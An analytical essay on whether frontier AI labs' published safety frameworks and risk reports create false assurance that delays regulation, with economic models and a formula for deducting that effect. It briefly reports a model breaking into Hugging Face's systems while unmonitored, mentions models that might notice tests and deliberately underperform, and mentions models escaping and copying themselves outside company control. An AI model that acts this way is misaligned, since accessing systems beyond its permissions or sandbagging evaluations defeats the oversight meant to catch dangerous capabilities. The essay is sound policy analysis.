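# False assurance as a deduction from the benefit of AI lab safety work

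## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI company's safety work can lower the risk of a catastrophe directly but also raise it indirectly, by making people outside the company less careful. Filters that block requests for help with a weapon lower the risk directly, as do tests that catch a dangerous model before its release. But a legislator who hears about the tests may decide that a bill on AI can wait. If the tests justify less confidence than the legislator took from them, the delay adds risk. Some critics of the industry believe this indirect effect cancels much of the direct benefit. Others think it is small, or that published safety work makes strict laws easier to pass.

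The companies at issue are the frontier AI labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The safety documents that come up most often are from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. The harms at issue are very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" only for the worst potential harms of advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilization of global systems.

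### Visible safety work

Visible safety work is the part of a lab's safety effort that outsiders can see: research papers, safety frameworks, test reports and pledges. Outsiders cannot see much of the rest, including most security engineering and most monitoring of models inside the company, so it cannot reassure them.

The test reports have grown long and technical. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers threat modelling, tests of weapons-related and cyber capabilities, independent external testing, and the possibility that a model notices a test and deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument in numbered claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) is low. In its limitations section, the company concedes that its models might have stronger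 covert capabilities than it believes. Pledges tend to be shorter and more personal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for AI legislation and then the voluntary steps the company has taken towards them.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. Typically, the company defines capability thresholds and commits to particular safeguards once a model crosses one (Singhal 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR later counted twelve developers with such a policy. In its early form, the idea included a readiness to stop. The UK government's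 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists nine practices for AI companies, and under the first, a company should be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards it specified in advance are not in place.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents and are now partly a legal matter. Singhal notes that California requires large frontier developers to publish one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also names New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among the laws that built on these frameworks.

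### The current frameworks

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on 2 December. GovAI recounts that the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It promises regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases, and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments." Some further commitments apply only if Anthropic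 can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

The latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed on its page *The Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes the changes. The framework rests mainly on "critical capability levels," the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, and it recommends stronger protection against theft for models that cross the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The October report on Gemini 4 Argon already applies the new tier.

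Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the newest edition. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds in each area. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, and it is to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would suffice. OpenAI (2026) published a companion document in May to show how it meets new legal duties, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

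That framework is due for replacement or at least heavy revision. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach. The announcement followed a break-in by one of its models into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the company's first, under the existing framework.

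These documents change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years and Google four in 23 months. Revision is desirable in a young field, but a reader's confidence may rest on a version no longer in force. Someone who read Anthropic's 2023 policy may still believe that the company has committed to a fixed level of safety regardless of its competitors. That is no longer true, although Anthropic has explained the change openly and at length.

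### Net effect and the deduction

An estimate of a lab's net effect on catastrophic risk compares the world as it is with a world in which the lab, or some part of its work, is missing. This comparison makes sense only if the size of the risk depends on what people do. Amodei argues that it depends on the choices of both the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and rejects the view that AI development is a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On this account, an estimate that counts only the builders' choices is incomplete.

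The gross benefit is the reduction in catastrophic risk that an estimator credits to the lab's safety work before subtracting anything. The deduction is the risk that false assurance adds. Suppose a lab's safety work cuts the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, but also leads a legislature to postpone a law, and the delay adds a quarter of a point. The net benefit is then three quarters of a point. The postponed law is an example of displaced policy, meaning a law or rule that is late, weak or missing because people feel reassured.

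The deduction should include only harm caused by false assurance. A lab may also raise risk by selling powerful models and so pushing its rivals to hurry. That harm may be larger, but it doesn't depend on anyone's confidence and needs its own entry. The deduction should also exclude the loss of any bill that would have failed anyway because of lobbying, partisan deadlock or worry about foreign competition, even if legislators' confidence was misplaced.

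### False and warranted assurance

Suppose a swimming pool hires a lifeguard, and parents who see the lifeguard's chair watch their children less closely. Some of this relaxation is reasonable, because a lifeguard does prevent drownings. But if this lifeguard can see only the deep end, the parents of children in the shallow end have no good reason to relax. Warranted assurance is the part of the parents' confidence that the lifeguard's real coverage supports, and false assurance is the rest. The pool may still be safer than before, or it may be more dangerous, depending on how many children the lifeguard saves and how much less closely the parents watch.

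Confidence in an AI company's safety can be split the same way. Warranted assurance is the part that the evidence supports, and false assurance is the part that goes beyond the evidence and is caused by the company's visible safety work. A person who trusts AI companies out of general optimism about technology may well be wrong, but safety work did not cause that error, so it is not part of the deduction.

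Singhal draws a related distinction, borrowed from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, between the absence of threats and the absence of fear, and argues that safety frameworks mostly provide the second. A company sets limits and checks that its model stays within them, which reassures everyone, but the danger arises from how the model, its users and other systems interact. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly while the wider system remained unsafe. Singhal argues this from definitions and does not measure whether people feel reassured. Singhal also grants that some of the measures, such as restricting a model's access to dangerous tools, can lower real risk. At least some of the reassurance is therefore warranted, and how much depends on how well the frameworks and test reports hold up under scrutiny.

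The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the gap. Before it, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it judged most risky, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that no monitoring was running on the model that got out because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An outsider who had read the company's framework and assumed that someone was watching all such models was wrong. The deduction depends on whether many outsiders believed this, and whether any of them would have pressed for tighter rules had they known better.

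### What false assurance is not

Safetywashing is the presentation of work or products as safer than they are, whether by intent or by carelessness. The word follows "greenwashing," the older term for misleading claims about the environment. A company might talk about "safety" when it means that its chatbot is polite, or it might set up a safety team, show the team to journalists and give it little power. Critics were already sorting the harms of the practice in 2023, and named four:

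- confusion, as words like "safety" lose their meaning and people lose track of which problems matter;
- accidental harm, as people work for or fund a harmful company because they misjudge it;
- false security, a mistaken sense of progress that leaves people doing too little about the danger and failing to prepare in other ways;
- a thwarted incentive, since a company that already gets credit for being safe has less reason to become safe.

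The third item is an early statement of the false-assurance argument. It gives no estimate of the harm's size and ties the harm to misleading conduct. Safetywashing is something a company does, while false assurance is a state of mind in an audience, so either can occur without the other. Crude safetywashing may convince no one, and an honest report full of caveats can produce false assurance in people who read only the headline or know only that a report exists. Proof that a lab is sincere therefore does not show that its deduction is zero.

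Risk compensation is the tendency of people who feel protected to take more risk, as when the owner of the pool hires the lifeguard and then lets in twice as many swimmers. A safety framework has something of this built in, since good enough safeguards permit a company to deploy a model it would otherwise hold back. This is sensible if the safeguards work as well as the company believes. If they don't, the company has persuaded itself to do something dangerous, and an estimator should lower the gross benefit to reflect that. In both cases the people who relax are inside the lab doing the safety work, whereas in false assurance they are somebody else, usually with much less information.

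Uneven adoption is the hardest of these ideas to keep apart from false assurance. Safety measures take time, money and computing power, so where no law requires them, only careful labs adopt them. The careless labs move faster, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their research, until the least cautious company leads the field. More safety research then makes matters worse, because every new precaution slows down only the labs that were already careful. Anthropic gives a version of this argument as its reason for rewriting its own policy, saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It adds that this has not happened yet. The argument's weak point is the size of the slowdown. The leading labs differ in their safety practices but have stayed fairly close in capability, which suggests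 that caution has so far slowed labs only modestly.

Uneven adoption does not depend on anyone being mistaken, and would occur even if every legislator had read and understood every test report. Clearer caveats would reduce false assurance but would not affect uneven adoption. The two are easy to confuse because binding rules for all developers would remedy both. They can also reinforce each other. If false assurance delays such rules, careless labs have longer to pull ahead. Anyone who estimates both has to avoid counting that harm twice.

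### Whose confidence matters

Visible safety work has several audiences. Legislators decide whether a bill passes and how strict it is. Regulators decide how strictly to enforce existing laws. Where a law is built on company frameworks, as in California, much of the regulators' information comes from the companies. Voters determine how much a politician gains or loses by taking up the subject. The audience also includes investors and recruits, and a reputation for safety can bring a lab money and talented staff, which may speed up its work on more powerful models.

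Legislators, regulators and voters matter most here, since displaced policy can come about only through people who make laws, apply them or vote for those who do. An investor who trusts a lab too much does a different kind of harm, closer to the accidental harm on the 2023 list, and its effect on risk depends on what the lab does with the money. Legislators, regulators and voters also don't all see the same work. A regulator may read a risk report in full, while most voters will at best have heard that the company takes safety seriously, so the same report can give the regulator warranted assurance and the voters false assurance.

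## Arguments that visible safety work weakens regulation, and arguments that it strengthens it

The claim that a lab's safety work can backfire is a chain of four steps, each with its own requirements:

1. People outside the company notice its safety work. They needn't read any of it, since news that a framework or a safety team exists may be enough, but the news has to reach somebody with influence over the law.
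2. They take the work as proof that the company has the danger in hand. At least some of that confidence has to be false assurance.
3. Demand for binding rules falls. The reassured people must be ones who would otherwise have pressed for rules, and their pressure must have mattered to a bill that was neither doomed nor certain to pass.
4. The lost rules would have cut risk by more than the safety work does. The rules must therefore have been well designed and enforceable, and the work must be fairly weak.

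If visible safety work prevents some rules from being adopted, that loss reduces the work's net benefit even if the rules were worth less than the work. Only critics who want the work to stop need to show that the rules were worth more. Defenders of safety frameworks often concede that outsiders may think too well of the work, but they expect demand for rules to rise rather than fall.

### Overselling, and perceived safety

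In 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Simeon Campos, who was then working on AI standards in European and international bodies, compared such policies with ordinary risk management. A nuclear regulator sets an acceptable yearly probability of damage to a reactor's core, and designers must show that their plant stays below it. Anthropic had set no such number. It wrote that a model at its third safety level (ASL-3) was "unlikely" to survive and copy itself outside the company's control. Campos pointed out that one chance in ten and one in a thousand are both unlikely, and that the difference matters a great deal when the harm is a catastrophe.

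Campos also criticized a clause in the general template for such policies that would let a company keep building more powerful models if it believed that less careful rivals posed a greater danger. Every leading lab believes it is one of the careful ones, so the clause would excuse them all. Campos acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weak version. In the 2026 rewrite, however, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, on the grounds that rivals might not pause, which suggests that Campos's concern was justified.

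The charge most relevant to false assurance is that the policies let companies oversell and underdeliver, because praise for the ambitious general idea also made weak policies at particular companies look good. Campos expected legislators to have trouble telling a strong policy from a weak one, because nobody had quantified the details that separated them. They would probably choose the weak one, since it seemed to promise safety without slowing progress. Campos wanted companies to rename the documents "voluntary safety commitments", admit in them that the measures might not be enough, and link to rules that would be enough. Anthropic's current policy comes close to the last of these by including separate recommendations for the whole industry.

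These repairs take little effort and would reduce false assurance while keeping all the safety work. But Campos was making a prediction, and named no legislator whom a framework had misled. One respondent complained that the post was almost entirely about whether the policies were adequate, even though their supporters did not claim they were. The respondent thought the real disagreement was whether modest rules now make better rules harder to pass later, and expected many more chances to legislate as AI's economic importance grew. Campos thought dangerous systems might arrive before governments could revise a weak first attempt. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing, because a few years of misplaced confidence do little harm if the danger is decades off but a great deal if it is sooner.

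Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, advised safety researchers not to work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and gave four reasons. Safety methods cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the models, and many of those methods also help improve products. Competition pushes safety staff towards commercial work. Looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

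Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to the post, observed that futile research would be wasteful but not harmful, so much of the case for harm had to rest on the effect on outsiders. In response, Ellen distinguished actual from perceived safety. A lab depends on investors, customers and governments, any of which could restrain it if they thought it dangerous. Ellen believes that research inside a lab does almost nothing for actual safety, because nobody can adequately control such general systems, but raises perceived safety. In her view, this prevents outside restraint, the one thing that would help.

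Cotton-Barratt agreed that Ellen's conclusion follows from the premise that control is impossible, but had good reason to be much less sure of the premise. If control is impossible, the gross benefit of safety research is close to zero, and almost any false assurance outweighs it. If the research works even moderately well, as Cotton-Barratt thought it might, false assurance has to do a lot of harm before the work does net harm. Ellen's conclusion therefore depends mostly on a technical claim about control, and people who reject that claim can accept everything Ellen says about perceptions and still want the research to continue.

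Cotton-Barratt also doubted that investors or regulators could tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, one more good researcher adds some real safety but hardly any reassurance. Ellen called this "a fair argument". The argument weakens the career advice, but it doesn't settle whether labs get too much credit for having a safety team at all. Another respondent to the same line of argument thought that if careful people stayed away, the labs would keep advertising their safety with less careful staff.

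### The comparison with tobacco

Some critics see a precedent in the tobacco industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "deny and delay" playbook that industries used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies paid for research that cast doubt on the harm, then urged governments to wait for better evidence. To show how little the language has changed, the paper quotes a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a physicist who argued against climate action in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024.

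Their evidence on AI is about who controls what the public knows. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top twenty organizations by papers accepted at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not disclose. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) adds a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

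The comparison with tobacco companies holds up reasonably well for control over evidence. If a lab publishes its reassuring results and withholds the disturbing ones, outsiders will be more confident than they should be. The comparison is much weaker for the public message. Tobacco companies wanted people to believe that nobody had proved a hazard, whereas the leading AI labs describe a hazard and explain how they plan to manage it. Doubt about a danger and trust in the company managing it can both delay a law, but only misplaced trust counts toward the deduction for false assurance.

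Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's AI bill, SB 1047, saying there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In the passages that Casper and colleagues quote, these politicians doubt the danger and express no trust in any company's safety work. If those were their real reasons, false assurance did not cause the bill's defeat, and stronger warnings from the labs' own researchers would have helped it.

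Hiscott concedes that some AI leaders stress the risks of their own products, and offers the cynical explanation that they do so to present themselves as the only people who can deal with the danger. On this account, regulators then rely on the companies for guidance, and everyone gets a false sense that matters are under control. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because denials and warnings from AI leaders would both count as evidence for it. Testing it would require checking whether regulators who hear about the danger mostly from the labs go on to favour weaker rules than those who hear about it from others.

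The filter cigarette may be a better parallel than the disputed science. Manufacturers sold filters and "light" brands to smokers who were already worried about their health, and some switched when they might have quit. Like an AI company that publishes a safety framework, the manufacturers acknowledged the worry and offered a remedy. But light cigarettes gave smokers little or no protection, while the filters AI companies use to block help with biological weapons do stop some dangerous requests.

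Both pieces end with a call for rules that would make companies document and report their risks. Hiscott notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases, and suggests that governments could begin by holding the companies to their own standards. Hiscott, a critic of the industry, is using its voluntary commitments to argue for legislation, as supporters of frameworks hoped people would.

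### The case that frameworks make laws easier to pass

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to refine and promote responsible scaling policies, argued in 2023 that these voluntary policies would make good regulation more likely. Christiano did not think they could replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them, nobody would oversee them properly, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. In Christiano's view, though, a published policy would give legislators a draft to improve on and show them what companies already do, and so what a law could reasonably require. It would also make the idea of stopping for safety respectable, and give companies and officials practice in procedures that a law would need.

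Publication also makes a lab's safety commitments easier to criticize, because outsiders can object to a particular threshold or a missing audit more easily than to a vague promise to be careful. Christiano welcomed such criticism, partly because it could help persuade governments to require more than the companies offered.

Christiano thought that a very good policy, well carried out, might cut risk tenfold. That would still leave a lot of risk, and Christiano accepted that people could reasonably refuse to call a company "responsible" if it imposed a 1% chance of human extinction, and that the name would be a mistake if it gave "a false sense of security". Christiano also said that evidence that these policies made regulation harder would be a cause for "significant reservations". Campos and Christiano therefore agreed on much, including the possible harm from the name, and disagreed mainly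 about how governments would respond. Christiano's evidence on that point was thin, consisting of a personal impression supported by conversations with people who knew more about policy.

One respondent to Christiano argued that if governments used the companies' approach as a template for law, they would also copy its omissions, such as its neglect of established risk management and its narrow list of harms. Such a law might pass more easily than a stronger one but achieve less. Weakened rules also count as displaced policy, so a new law doesn't by itself prove that frameworks have helped.

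Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR to develop the policies, also defended them in 2023. He began by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through that marriage, had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought something like the current path had a more than 10% chance of leading to a world run by misaligned AI, and he would have preferred a global pause. Few people shared that view, but he argued that commitments to pause under specified conditions could also appeal to people who thought the danger was distant or small, and that a broad coalition would make well-designed regulation easier to get.

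Karnofsky acknowledged the false-assurance objection that governments might treat companies' safety frameworks as sufficient and either not regulate or simply write them into law. He argued that the frameworks do little harm whether political support for strict rules is strong or weak. If support is strong, legislators will treat the industry's practices as a minimum and go further. If it is weak, industry standards that include a conditional pause are much better than nothing.

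This reasoning assumes that visible safety work doesn't affect political support for regulation. Critics claim that it does, and that a country that would have demanded strict rules ends up with few people wanting them. Karnofsky's answer deals well with the fear that frameworks will limit how strict legislation can be when people already want it, but not with the fear that people will stop wanting it.

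### How the hopes have fared

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the policy's original aims, which included pushing companies to build safeguards faster, trying out practices that regulators could later require, and creating a shared understanding of the risks. None of these aims needed ironclad promises. A safeguard that many companies use can influence a law even if each company is free to drop it.

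Anthropic's safety framework has had some success as a template. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that governments have since begun to require such documents. Legitimacy has been harder to win. In February 2026 the company judged that governments had moved slowly, that politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level in the United States. Anthropic blames the political climate, not public reassurance. The company has a stake in this explanation, but it is plausible, since a government keen on economic growth could be slow to regulate even without false assurance.

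Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and that the old policy's text allowed for this if rivals did not make similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause alone, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as an explicit commitment and said that people should hold the company to it.

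This is good evidence that even people who follow the subject closely can have more confidence in a framework than its text supports, but it is poor evidence that such confidence weakens demand for laws. People who argue about these policies on specialist forums are not typical voters or legislators, and many of them want strict rules anyway.

### Research that alarms people

A safety team's findings can also frighten people. In the exchange with Ellen, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that staff who monitor models well for dangerous capabilities could reduce outsiders' confidence early enough to matter. More safety work would then mean less false assurance, so the deduction might not be positive. Ellen replied that a company can turn even this into marketing by boasting that its models are so powerful that it needs a whole team to watch them. The same report might well have both effects, worrying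 regulators while impressing customers.

Anthropic had counted on something like Cotton-Barratt's effect. When a model crossed a capability threshold, the company planned to show governments and other developers its evidence and urge them to act. Anthropic now says this plan mostly failed because the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies have also given unclear results, and by the time researchers finish one, a more powerful model is available. Karnofsky writes that nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

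The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold because, as GovAI explains, reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Silence could then have misled outsiders about the risk. Strict promises may make a company's warnings less reliable even as they make the company more careful.

Safety research does sometimes produce clear warnings, though. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra was much harder to read as reassurance than an inconclusive biology test. Such research lowers false assurance if the company publishes it promptly and states the findings plainly.

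### Two economic models

Economists have studied the same dispute in other industries. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2015) imagine a firm that would rather change nothing and a regulator that wants it to behave better. The regulator can compel the firm at any time, but doing so costs both of them extra, in inspections for the regulator and paperwork for the firm. Both would therefore prefer voluntary improvement to a legal order.

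If the firm had no credible way to improve voluntarily, the regulator would act at once. When the firm has one, the regulator is tempted to wait and save the cost of enforcement. But if the firm expects the regulator to wait forever, it will do nothing, and a regulator that expects this will step in. So neither side can settle on a fixed plan, and in the model's equilibrium each acts at an unpredictable moment, at an average rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

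The firm improves voluntarily at a rate of r(s − q)/q, where r is the rate at which both sides discount the future, s is the regulator's benefit from better behaviour, and q is its extra cost of enforcement. The regulator acts at a rate of rc/k, where c is what better behaviour costs the firm and k is the added burden of doing it under a legal order. If r is 5% a year, s is four times q, and c is twice k, the firm acts at a rate of 15% a year and the regulator at 10%. The public then waits four years on average for an improvement, which comes by law in 40% of cases. If enforcement becomes twice as expensive, the average wait rises to nearly seven years. Oddly, the law then comes first in two thirds of cases, because a regulator that is reluctant to act will tolerate a firm that is slower to improve.

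On average, the regulator does as well by waiting as by acting at once. The delay benefits the firm and harms the people the rule would protect. When Egorov and Harstad add activists who can boycott the firm, the regulator is more likely to act during a boycott than after one. If activists called off a campaign because a company seemed responsible, regulation would tend to come later. In the version published in 2017, Egorov and Harstad note that their predictions fit the greater reliance on self-regulation and activism in the United States and on public regulation in Europe.

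No one in this model is mistaken, and the regulator waits because, knowing all the costs, it makes sense to wait. So if a government holds off on regulation while AI companies make voluntary commitments, the delay doesn't by itself show that anyone was fooled. An estimator who wants to count the harm from such calculated waiting should list it separately from false assurance. But the model assumes that voluntary improvement is permanent and protects the public as well as a law would. Safety frameworks do not meet that standard, because companies can and do rewrite them. If a regulator waited because it believed the frameworks would last, it would be mistaken, and that part of the delay would count as false assurance.

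*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how voluntary action can lead to stricter rules. The government does not know how much a cleaner technology costs, and at first expects it to be too expensive to require. Two competing firms know the true cost, and the one that can use the technology more cheaply adopts it early, at a loss. The government concludes that the technology is affordable and makes it compulsory. The firm then recovers its loss because the rule hurts its rival more.

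The government has no reason to believe a firm that merely says the technology is cheap, because the firm profits from the rule whether the true cost is high or low. The government therefore looks at what the firm spends, but this can also mislead. If future profits matter enough, a firm will sometimes adopt the technology even when it is expensive, and the government may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

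Denicolò's main example is the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its new standards on it. The industry's association strongly opposed the rules, which California introduced in 1992. DuPont similarly began to lobby for limits on ozone-destroying chemicals when it held patents on the substitutes. Denicolò admits that the theory applies only under restrictive conditions and offers it as an addition to the idea of pre-emption, not a replacement.

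The order of events cannot show which theory fits a given case. Stricter laws often follow voluntary action, but this would also happen if companies had tried to prevent a law and failed, or had only managed to soften it. A company's lobbying is better evidence, because a company acting to pre-empt a rule would prefer no rule, while one acting to send a signal may campaign for it. Whether voluntary action makes ordinary voters more or less supportive of regulation is a separate question, which researchers can test by experiment.

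By Denicolò's argument, AI companies' frameworks and pledges count for little because they are cheap to write, while safeguards that cost money and annoy customers count for more. Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and that some other companies now use similar filters against biological weapons. A legislator could fairly conclude that a law requiring them would be affordable. But Anthropic also says that it may be unable to meet the strictest safeguards without collective action, and cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic takes this as a reason for governments to get involved, but a legislator worried about cost could take it as a reason to hold back. Voluntary safeguards may therefore make it easier to pass rules about as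 strict as current practice, but do little to help pass the stricter rules that more dangerous models would need.

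## How an impact estimate can include the effect

Few people who believe that a lab's safety work does harm through false assurance have put a number on the harm. One reader made a rough attempt in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers, in a discussion of Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Another reader had asked people to score the leading labs by their influence on the future per dollar spent. The worst lab would get −100, a lab half as bad would get −50, and a lab that did good would get a positive score.

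The commenter rated an average lab at −100 and Anthropic at −75. In the commenter's view, Anthropic makes things worse on balance by adding to competition, but a superintelligent AI under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. The commenter also saw a "significant (< 50%) probability" that Anthropic is the worst company of all in its actual consequences, because its focus on safety, which is greater than its rivals' but still insufficient, might create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation.

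That is a probability that the ranking flips, and it can't serve as a deduction because the commenter did not say how bad things would be if it flipped. Suppose the chance is 30%, the worst of the other labs scores −120, and Anthropic scores its median of −75 if the ranking doesn't flip. If false assurance lowered Anthropic's score to −125, its average would be −90, still better than an ordinary lab's. If false assurance lowered it to −300, the average would be about −143, which is much worse. The comment is consistent with both. The median doesn't help to choose between them, since it stays the same however bad the flipped case is, as long as that case has less than a 50% chance.

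The scores also have no unit that could be converted into a probability of catastrophe. False assurance probably doesn't grow in proportion to spending. If outsiders can't tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one, as Cotton-Barratt suspected, the first few million dollars produce most of the reassurance.

Another participant in the discussion thought Anthropic was doing more damage than OpenAI, but for a different reason. They argued that Anthropic gives people who worry about existential risk a strong incentive to keep quiet or endorse the company's line. The participant would not give relative scores, because the uncertainty "spans orders of magnitude", but thought all the scores would be negative. If people who would have campaigned for strict rules join a lab instead, the rules may well end up weaker. But this can happen without anyone overestimating the lab's safety, so an estimator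 should list it separately from false assurance.

More favourable estimates tend to state the direction of the policy effect but not its size. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano did not say by how much good company policies would raise the chance of effective regulation. If such policies cut risk tenfold, say from a 10% chance of extinction to 1%, the omission hardly matters, because a law could remove at most the remaining percentage point. The world would be better off without the policies only if a very strong law had been almost certain to pass. But Christiano's main concern was whether companies would adopt good policies and carry them out well. If they don't, the gross benefit shrinks and there is more risk left for a law to remove, so a modest loss of regulation could matter a great deal.

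### The formula

An estimator needs two quantities for each law or rule that false assurance might displace: how far its chance of passing falls, and how much risk it would remove if it passed. The deduction is the sum of their products:

deduction = sum over policies of (fall in the chance of passing × risk reduction if passed)

For example, if a law would cut catastrophic risk by 2 percentage points and false assurance lowers its chance of passing by 3 percentage points, the deduction is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 percentage points.

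Most people would struggle to guess the fall in a law's chance directly. It is easier to split it into three parts and multiply them:

- **Excess belief** is the share of the audience who think the labs have the danger in hand because of visible safety work, and who would not think so if they had judged the evidence correctly.
- **Sensitivity** is the fraction of those people who stop supporting the policy as a result.
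- **Passage** is the number of points by which the policy's chance of passing falls for each point of support it loses.

Suppose excess belief is 20% of voters and sensitivity is 0.3. Support for the law then falls by 6 points. If each lost point of support lowers the law's chance of passing by half a point, that chance falls by 3 points.

Excess belief depends partly on how much confidence the frameworks and test reports deserve, which researchers have studied by examining the documents. Sensitivity is zero for people who never supported the law. It can be negative, because someone who trusts the companies may conclude that they could easily comply with a law and that passing one would do no harm. Passage is close to zero for a bill that is certain to fail or certain to pass, and highest for one that is a few votes short.

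An estimator should calculate the effect on legislators separately, since one reassured committee chair can matter more than a million reassured voters. Legislators also listen to voters, so to avoid double counting, a total for both groups should include only the part of the legislators' reluctance that does not come from their constituents.

The risk reduction should include only what the law would add to the voluntary work already under way and to any other laws on the list. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports three of Amodei's proposals for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. These would catch many of the same failures, so each might cut risk by one point on its own, while all three together cut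 it by only two.

Some restrictions might not reduce risk. Christiano thought that a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have ambiguous effects, because developers might later catch up quickly with more hardware, or the work might move to countries with laxer rules. One respondent disputed the hardware argument, noting that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical precedent for it. An estimator who agrees with Christiano should deduct about zero for losing such a pause, even if false assurance was the only reason it failed.

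The calculation changes slightly if a law passes in a weaker form or passes late. If false assurance moves 3 points of probability from a strong law that cuts risk by 2 points to a weak one that cuts it by half a point, the expected loss is 0.045 points instead of 0.06. A delayed law leaves the public without its protection in the meantime. If its 2 points of benefit would build up evenly over ten years, a one-year delay loses 0.2 points, and a 10% chance of causing that delay is an expected loss of 0.02 points. But if most of the danger falls within two or three years, a one-year delay could lose almost none or most of the law's benefit, depending on when the delay occurs.

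### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a lab's safety work cuts catastrophic risk by 0.3 percentage points and a strong law would cut it by 2. If false assurance lowers the law's chance of passing by 3 percentage points, the deduction is 0.06 points of risk, a fifth of the gross benefit, which leaves a net reduction of 0.24 points.

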